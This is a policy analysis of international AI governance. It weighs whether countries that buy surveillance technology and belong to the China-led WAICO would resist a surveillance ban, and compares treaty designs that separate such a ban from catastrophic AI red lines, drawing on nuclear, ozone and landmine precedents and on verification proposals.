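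Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026. The organisation is meant to keep the development of AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, including Russia, Iran and Myanmar, but also Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Senegal. China became the first country to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it on 6 November, by which time WAICO had 38 founding members (Xinhua).

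A council of members makes WAICO's decisions and a secretariat carries them out. Any state may join. The organisation's first priority is to help members acquire AI skills and services through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It is also meant to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and to support the UN's work on AI. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* adds principles including respect for sovereignty and for the "diversity of civilizations".

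Neither the ministry's summary nor the conference statement mentions surveillance. The statement calls for stronger protection of personal information, but in a passage about making data easier to use. It says more about other dangers, calling for AI to always remain under human control, for leading companies to put guardrails on their models, and for governments to work together to stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI. These passages are fairly close to the catastrophic red lines, although they are not binding and do not define what would count as a violation.

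WAICO members have not promised to oppose a surveillance ban. Before WAICO started work, Xinhua reported that joining would not stop a country from cooperating with others or put unnecessary constraints on its AI development. That assurance makes WAICO easy to join, but also an unlikely place to negotiate binding limits of any kind, including red lines on catastrophic AI risks.

Michael Caster of the rights group ARTICLE 19 expects WAICO to influence its members more gradually. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), he argues that an institution shapes what officials accept as good practice when it trains them, sets standards and builds networks. Members could then promote China's approach in more powerful forums. He calls Serbia's membership a "wake-up call" for Europe.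 In the same collection, Veronika Blablová of CEIAS is more doubtful about WAICO's ability to make rules. She thinks it may mostly gather projects China already had with individual countries, though it could also give Beijing a standing group of supporters at the UN.

### A forum with every government in it

The UN offers these countries a forum that neither the United States nor China controls. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss non-military AI. It also created a scientific panel of 40 experts to inform the dialogue. The first dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, a week before the signing in Shanghai.

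In Geneva, Washington argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Beijing presented its cheap, openly available models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Neither position depends on surveillance, and only Beijing's addressed how a country could afford AI.

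*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University, suggests that the UN handle more contentious subjects by "drawing clear red lines on security issues" while setting aside differences on development. That would suit campaigners for red lines on catastrophic AI risks. It could hurt the campaign against surveillance, because the report doesn't classify surveillance as either a security or a development issue, and a government could easily treat police cameras as a development issue.

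Washington has meanwhile tried to discourage countries from joining both American and Chinese AI projects. In June 2026, 35 countries signed its AI Opportunity Statement. The State Department later drafted a letter to them that argued against joining overlapping projects because "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft did not name China or WAICO, and in August it was still unsent (The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*).

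Many governments seem to want what the letter warns against. Kenya and Serbia belong to both WAICO and Western-led AI groups. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened for signature in 2024, and its ambassador signed the Shanghai agreement on 31 July 2026 (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

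### Do purchases predict positions?

WAICO membership allows a rough test of the swing-state idea. The organisation has 37 members besides China, so even if all of them had bought Chinese surveillance AI, at least 46 of the 83 customers in the trade data would still be outside it. Buying the technology evidently does not commit a government to joining China's organisation.

A better test would compare buyers with non-buyers that had similar incomes and politics. Autocracies may be more likely both to buy Chinese cameras and to join Chinese-led bodies. A simple count would then make it look as if buying the cameras led countries to join, when their form of government explained both. Joining WAICO is also an imperfect measure of a government's views on surveillance. Brazil is a founding member, but its Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would ban social scoring by the state and restrict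 live biometric identification in public.

Governments that joined WAICO cite development as their reason. Ethiopia's technology ministry cited its commitment to AI, "digital transformation and international technology cooperation", in Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China was making inroads in Southeast Asia by helping to build AI capacity. Governments rarely disclose less respectable motives, so such statements deserve some suspicion, but they do match what China offers. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites about 5,000 training opportunities and Chinese models that users can download, modify and run much more cheaply than the leading American ones. Wong and Fedasiuk, who want Washington to compete harder, also partly attribute China's gains in developing countries to its promises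 of inclusive, "development-centric" AI.

Debt is another possible explanation. An article by Ludovika, a Hungarian public-service university, argues that Kenya and Ethiopia had little choice but to sign because they owed China for large infrastructure projects. It also notes that only 10 of Africa's 55 states joined at first, which is hard to explain if debt was the main cause. Angola, which has borrowed more from China than any other African country, is not on SESEC's list. Debt may have mattered in some cases, but Kenya's record of joining Western initiatives suggests that it joins most things that might bring it technology or influence.

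Governments have their own reasons for wanting sovereignty. The Bennett School (2026) at the University of Cambridge analysed 327 official policy documents and concluded that describing AI policy as a race between the United States and China misrepresents how countries approach it. According to Yao, India, Brazil and Malaysia are trying to build AI systems that they control. A government that resents foreign control of its technology may also resent foreign rules about its police, regardless of which country supplied its cameras.

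Cost and access to technology explain which countries have joined China's organisation better than past purchases of surveillance equipment do, although the evidence is mostly statements by governments and analysts. Calling these countries "swing states" is misleading if it suggests they will eventually choose a side, because many would prefer to have both Chinese models and American investment, with no foreign inspection of their police.

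### The price of their support

Opposition from countries that buy Chinese surveillance technology would hardly affect a deal between Washington and Beijing, but any one of them could hold up the text in a UN negotiation that required consensus.

If consensus fails, treaty conferences often decide by a two-thirds majority. With all 193 UN members voting, 65 votes against would block a text. Neither WAICO's 38 members nor the 40 or so weak democracies and autocracies among the 83 customers in the trade data could do this alone, though the data leave out the smallest economies. Opponents would need some help from other democracies, and might get it because mature democracies buy a great deal of this technology, and Britain and the United States have resisted limits on their own use of surveillance.

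Opposition from many countries would also make Beijing's position harder to judge. China could stay quiet while others asked for exceptions and then accept the weakened clause, so its silence would not show that it was willing to accept a strict ban. Campaigners who had expected a Chinese veto might be negotiating with Beijing when they needed to persuade other governments.

Catastrophic red lines depend mainly on the few countries whose companies can train the most powerful models, while a surveillance ban needs as many countries as possible because it protects people only where it is adopted. If Kenya rejected both, the loss from the red line on self-replicating systems would be small as long as nobody in Kenya was building one, but everyone in Nairobi would go without the protection of the surveillance ban. In the formula from the beginning, if many buyers refuse, *S*, the worth of the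 surveillance ban, falls much more than *C*, the worth of the catastrophic red lines. Their refusal would probably also lower *q*, the chance of getting the whole package, in a global text. Both effects favour leaving surveillance out, even if China has no objection.

Many of these governments, however, might be easier to persuade than Beijing. Kenya and Serbia already have laws that limit what their police may do with personal data, so a ban with moderate exceptions would harm them less than it would harm China. They also want things that richer countries can supply cheaply, such as training, computing time and models that work in local languages. In the terms of the worked example on issue linkage, offering concessions in return for a surveillance clause makes sense here because *h*, the harm that the limits do to the other side, is fairly low and *r*, how much the other side values each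 point the West gives up, is fairly high. Such a bargain would win votes for the clause in a global negotiation, but it would give Beijing no reason to sign.

Catastrophic red lines could lose the support of some of these countries even without a surveillance clause. Chinese models attract them because anyone can download and adapt them at little cost, and the conference statement in Shanghai called open source "vital" to inclusive development. But the scientists who met in London in April 2026 wanted dangerous models tested before release and, if necessary, delayed. A government that relies on free Chinese models may see that delay as another way for rich countries to keep the best technology. Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models, according to a Financial Times report that Chatham House cites. If Beijing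 restricted those downloads, these countries would lose less from a red line on open models and have less reason to follow Beijing.

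## Ways to separate or stage the two sets of commitments

If negotiators expect Beijing, Washington or the buyers of surveillance technology to reject a surveillance ban, they have several ways to keep it from blocking agreement on the catastrophic red lines. Treaties on nuclear tests, the ozone layer, conventional weapons and landmines each handled a contested demand differently. Two clauses serve as examples for comparing these approaches: the *Global Call*'s ban on AI help with weapons of mass destruction (the weapons clause) and the London meeting's ban on monitoring people for their politics or lawful expression (the surveillance clause).

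### Leaving the contested part out

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. They could not agree on underground tests, because small ones could look like earthquakes on monitoring instruments. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. In the summer of 1963 the three governments set underground tests aside and agreed in less than two weeks to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* counts 116 signatories to this agreement, usually called the Partial Test Ban Treaty. France and China never signed, and China tested its first bomb, above ground, in 1964.

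A narrow AI treaty would include the weapons clause and omit the surveillance clause. China would have to accept tests of its companies' models, perhaps with foreign inspectors present, but not limits on its police. This is fairly close to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which did not ban underground tests. Both superpowers wanted to keep developing warheads underground, much as Beijing wants to keep watching its population, and outsiders would struggle to detect violations of a ban on either activity.

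### Agreeing on a framework first

In March 1985, governments meeting in Vienna could not agree to cut chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant and aerosol gases that destroy ozone, so they signed a framework convention that committed them to do research, share data and keep meeting. They aimed to add a protocol on the gases by 1987. The Montreal Protocol followed in September of that year and required industrial countries to halve their consumption by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out. China joined only in 1991, after the other parties had set up a fund to cover developing countries' costs.

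A framework convention on AI might require its members to report incidents, share research and meet every year, with separate protocols for weapons and surveillance. China could join the convention and the weapons protocol without joining the surveillance protocol. On surveillance, it would only have to accept that the subject belonged on the agenda.

This approach would delay the measures that matter most to people who worry mainly about catastrophe. Until the weapons protocol took effect, nothing in the convention would oblige a company to stop its models from helping terrorists. The ozone negotiators took two and a half years to get from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol, and AI companies release several generations of models in that time.

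### Letting each state choose

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) covers landmines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms in separate protocols. Under Article 4, a state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may add others at any time.

For AI, the effect of such a minimum would depend on the number of protocols. If a treaty offered protocols on weapons, self-replication and surveillance, China could meet the requirement without accepting the surveillance protocol. If it offered only weapons and surveillance, China would have to accept both, as in a bundled treaty.

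A reluctant state can also block an optional protocol for everyone else, because the CCW's parties adopt new protocols by consensus. At their review conference in November 2026, a clear majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia opposed it. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened over the last two days. The proposed "protocol" became an "instrument" of no settled legal status, "negotiate" became "elaborate", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared. A group of experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), although the campaign Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

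An AI treaty could avoid this by letting a majority adopt protocols that bind only the states that accept them. China might then stay out of the whole treaty for fear that a later majority would attach a surveillance protocol. Drafters could instead finish both protocols before anyone signs, but that would let China help write a surveillance protocol it did not intend to join.

### Two treaties with different members

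A majority frustrated with one forum can negotiate a treaty in another, as happened with landmines. In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed only to tighten their restrictions on mines. Canada then invited governments that wanted a complete ban to negotiate one elsewhere, and they signed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the treaty as proof that middle powers and campaigners can produce binding law when the largest military powers refuse to join. A similar group banned cluster munitions in 2008, and *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) reports that states met in Laos this autumn to discuss those weapons. Løvold thinks that governments serious about autonomous weapons must now negotiate outside the CCW too.

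In the AI version, Washington and Beijing would negotiate the weapons clause, alone or with a few others, while a wider group of willing governments adopted the surveillance clause among themselves. This would separate the two much more fully than Helsinki's baskets, which grouped subjects but kept them in one text. People in the member countries would gain protection without waiting for Beijing. Those governments would probably still want to exempt their intelligence services, though, and members can leave a treaty. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that European countries had recently left the Mine Ban Treaty because of Russian threats. Members might be less likely to leave a surveillance treaty, since a country that stops monitoring its own dissidents doesn't make itself easier to invade, but a wave of terrorism or foreign sabotage would put pressure on them to do so.

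The designs compare as follows:

| Design | What China must accept | Surveillance if the first stage succeeds | Leverage lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow treaty | The weapons clause | No rule until new talks begin | All of it, on signature |
| Framework convention | A duty to discuss both subjects | On the agenda, but with no binding rule | Little before the weapons protocol |
| Optional protocols | The weapons clause, plus others if there is a minimum | A finished protocol that China can join later | Most of it |
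| Parallel treaties | The weapons clause | Protection in member countries only | All of it over China |

The leverage in the last column is the West's threat to withhold agreement on the catastrophic AI red lines until China accepts limits on surveillance. As in the worked example on issue linkage, Beijing could reasonably doubt this threat, because carrying it out would hurt the West too. Separating the two sets of commitments therefore gives up less leverage than it appears to.

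### Does "later" mean never?

Campaigners who distrust staging can point to the 1963 test ban. Its preamble, in the US National Archives copy, describes the parties as "determined to continue negotiations" towards ending all tests. The next limit came eleven years later, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground explosions at 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. A comprehensive ban followed only in 1996, and it remains in what *Nuclear Test Ban Treaties* calls "legal limbo" because some of the countries that must ratify it have not. The two countries each exploded more nuclear devices after 1963 than before.

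The partial treaty may even have delayed the full one. Much of the public pressure for a ban came from fear of radioactive fallout in milk and other food, and moving the tests underground removed most of that fear.

The ozone convention is the best evidence on the other side, but its negotiators worked in favorable circumstances. Two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Manufacturers could develop substitutes for the gases, and the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join. Governments had much less success when they used the same model for climate change in 1992. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which was supposed to set binding emissions cuts.

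Surveillance is more like underground nuclear testing than ozone. The Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol dealt with the same gases, so research under the first strengthened the case for the second. Tests of whether a model helps someone grow a pathogen would provide no evidence about police cameras, and a new discovery would be unlikely to persuade Beijing that surveillance harms the Chinese state. The ozone precedent is more encouraging for a move from vague commitments on catastrophic risks to precise ones, because both stages would address the same danger.

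The prospects are better in one respect than they were in 1963. Rights groups oppose surveillance for reasons unrelated to pandemics, so they would still have those reasons after an agreement on weapons. But they could lose allies if safety campaigners got the agreement they wanted and then lost interest in surveillance.

A long delay also doesn't prove that separation was a mistake. By 1963, five years of talks on a full test ban had produced nothing, and holding out longer would have meant more fallout. Separation could be justified for AI on the same grounds if Beijing would never have signed the combined text. But if that text had a real chance, governments that postponed part of it would probably be giving up decades of protection.

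### What the existing proposals do

The most detailed draft treaty, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), is deliberately narrow. It would stop anyone from building AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips.

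None of the draft's fifteen articles limits state surveillance. The draft mentions mass surveillance as a risk of advanced AI, but lists it among dangers that humanity "can probably survive".

An appendix sketches six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration, and both countries start tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels and exchange confidential information about their most consequential AI systems.
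3. They negotiate binding limits and try out ways to verify them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the time gained to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. They build it safely.

The stages cover only catastrophic risks, and none includes a surveillance ban or is planned to lead to one. The opening declaration would commit both countries to avoid using AI for "certain prohibited purposes", which could include surveillance, but the draft doesn't specify them. Adding a ban later would be difficult, because every amendment needs the consent of both Washington and Beijing. The drafters expect governments to spread the draft's provisions over several agreements, as governments did for nuclear weapons, so the drafters would presumably not object to a separate surveillance treaty.

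The *Global Call* is much less specific about form. Its organisers suggested that a group of willing countries promote red lines in the G7, the G20 and BRICS, and that the UN's scientific panel identify red lines clear enough to verify. Governments would endorse some red lines at the India summit in February 2026 and define more at the UN dialogue in July. By the end of the year, either the UN General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or ministers from willing states would launch talks on a binding treaty. Less than four weeks of the year remain, so governments have time for a resolution or a statement at most.

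The choice between a General Assembly resolution and a treaty would affect surveillance more than the organisers acknowledge. A resolution needs only a majority and is not binding, so it could easily repeat UNESCO's sentence against mass surveillance. A treaty among willing states could include a strict ban, but if China stayed out because of it, China would not be bound by the weapons clause either. The organisers want any treaty to contain one clear list of prohibitions, and they don't propose different instruments for different red lines.

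Governments could solve part of the problem by developing a clause on chemical weapons at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, where nobody would expect to discuss police cameras. Its members include the United States and China, and the organisers mention that it has begun listing ways that people could misuse AI to make such weapons.

### Review dates, disclaimers and export controls

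Separation does less harm to the surveillance agenda if the first agreement keeps the subject open, for example by setting a date to reconsider it. The superintelligence draft requires a review conference every three years, compared with every five for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But such a conference would only consider how well the agreement was meeting its existing aims, so the text would have to name surveillance as a subject for review.

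Even then, setting a date guarantees only a meeting, as the CCW's review conference showed in November. The test ban went further by letting one-third of its members call a conference on any proposed amendment, under Article II. In 1991 they used this right to propose extending the ban to underground tests. The attempt failed because an amendment also needed the votes of all three original parties, and the United States and Britain were opposed. A similar right in an AI treaty would have some value because smaller countries could make China and the United States defend their surveillance in public, but it would not let those smaller countries impose a ban.

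A disclaimer can keep a treaty from seeming to approve of what it leaves out. Article I of the 1963 test ban, in the text published by the American nuclear security organisation NTI, says that the parties still seek a treaty banning all tests, "including all such explosions underground". No government could therefore claim that the others had accepted underground testing by leaving it out. China might well agree to a general statement that an AI treaty implies no approval of uses it doesn't cover, since that wouldn't accuse it of anything. It would probably resist wording closer to the test ban's, which would commit it to seek a surveillance ban.

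Willing governments can also restrict exports of surveillance tools without China's agreement. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about 40 countries (not including China) coordinate their export controls, added some internet-monitoring systems to its lists in 2013. Since 2021, EU companies have needed a licence to export even unlisted surveillance technology if the authorities tell them that the buyer may use it for internal repression. In 2023, more than 20 governments endorsed a voluntary code of conduct on such exports.

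Export controls could cover much of the trade, since China supplies only a minority of the surveillance AI that countries import. Some buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers instead. The controls would also do little for people inside China, whose government can buy cameras from domestic companies. Their main advantage is that governments could act on surveillance while the red-line talks continue, and the events of 2019 suggest that Beijing would not necessarily leave those talks in response.

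### A clause that belongs to both agendas

Mass manipulation is hard to assign to either track. The *Global Call*'s sample clause would prohibit deploying systems that are more persuasive than human experts and are used to "manipulate large populations simultaneously". It covers personalised disinformation and influence operations aimed at elections and "social stability".

The clause combines a capability of the model with a use by its operator. A developer could test the capability before release, as it can with weapons capabilities. The use depends on personal data, because tailoring a message to each citizen requires information about what that citizen fears and believes. A government running such a campaign at home would need much of the information that a surveillance ban would stop it from collecting.

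Beijing might favor the manipulation clause as a way to restrict political speech, since its chatbot rules already use "social stability" for that purpose. If the weapons track included the clause unchanged, an agreement that did not mention surveillance could end up supporting censorship.

Drafters could split the rules on AI persuasion between the two agreements. The catastrophic-risk agreement would require developers to test how persuasive their models are and report the results, and the surveillance agreement would forbid governments from using personal profiles to manipulate their own citizens. But a government outside the surveillance agreement could still produce propaganda with a model that had undergone every required test.

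### Checking catastrophic limits means watching people

A treaty on catastrophic AI would itself need a lot of monitoring. The superintelligence draft calls for cameras in data centres, inspections, records of chip sales and access to training data, which can contain medical and financial records. It also suggests interviewing people who have worked on restricted research and tracking where they work. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. These people could be monitored without being suspected of anything, so a broadly worded surveillance ban might prohibit the monitoring that the catastrophic red lines depend on.

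The monitoring could also spread. The drafters cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability level falls threefold each year, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips to keep the same assurance. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips would shrink to one in about two and a half years, and home computers would eventually need monitoring too. The draft restricts research partly to prevent this, and the drafters consider monitoring people's own computers morally undesirable.

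They concede that a government could abuse some of these powers, but argue that superintelligence built without an agreement might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. That risk is a reason to accept some monitoring, but a Chinese researcher would still not know what the Ministry of Public Security will do with a register of AI experts.

The draft includes several safeguards. Inspectors may not take data away from a training site, and the agreement's technical body must log who looks at the data. Governments may not punish whistleblowers and must offer them asylum. Beijing would therefore have to let Chinese citizens report its violations to foreigners, which is a considerable demand. Surveillance would also make this rule hard to rely on, since a researcher whose messages the police can read is unlikely to report anything. The draft also lets a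 researcher's own government supervise interviews with foreign inspectors. It requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to Washington and Beijing unfiltered, which conflicts with the promise to protect whistleblowers' names.

Better technology could make verification less intrusive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips, so that the chips can answer users' questions but can't join a large training run. Inspectors would need to visit the data centre but wouldn't need to see any code. Another proposal is to attach a tamper-proof processor to each chip to check its work without revealing it. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of this processor in under two years, but that most of the methods they reviewed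 needed years of research. They point out that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology, so an early agreement would probably rely on more intrusive methods.

Even a treaty that leaves surveillance out needs some rules about it. The most useful might be to let governments use information collected for verification only to check compliance. Beijing would have a selfish reason to accept this, because the rule would also stop Washington from using what its inspectors learned in Chinese data centres for other purposes. Enforcing it inside China would be much harder, since foreign inspectors could not see whether the police had copied a list of researchers collected for verification.
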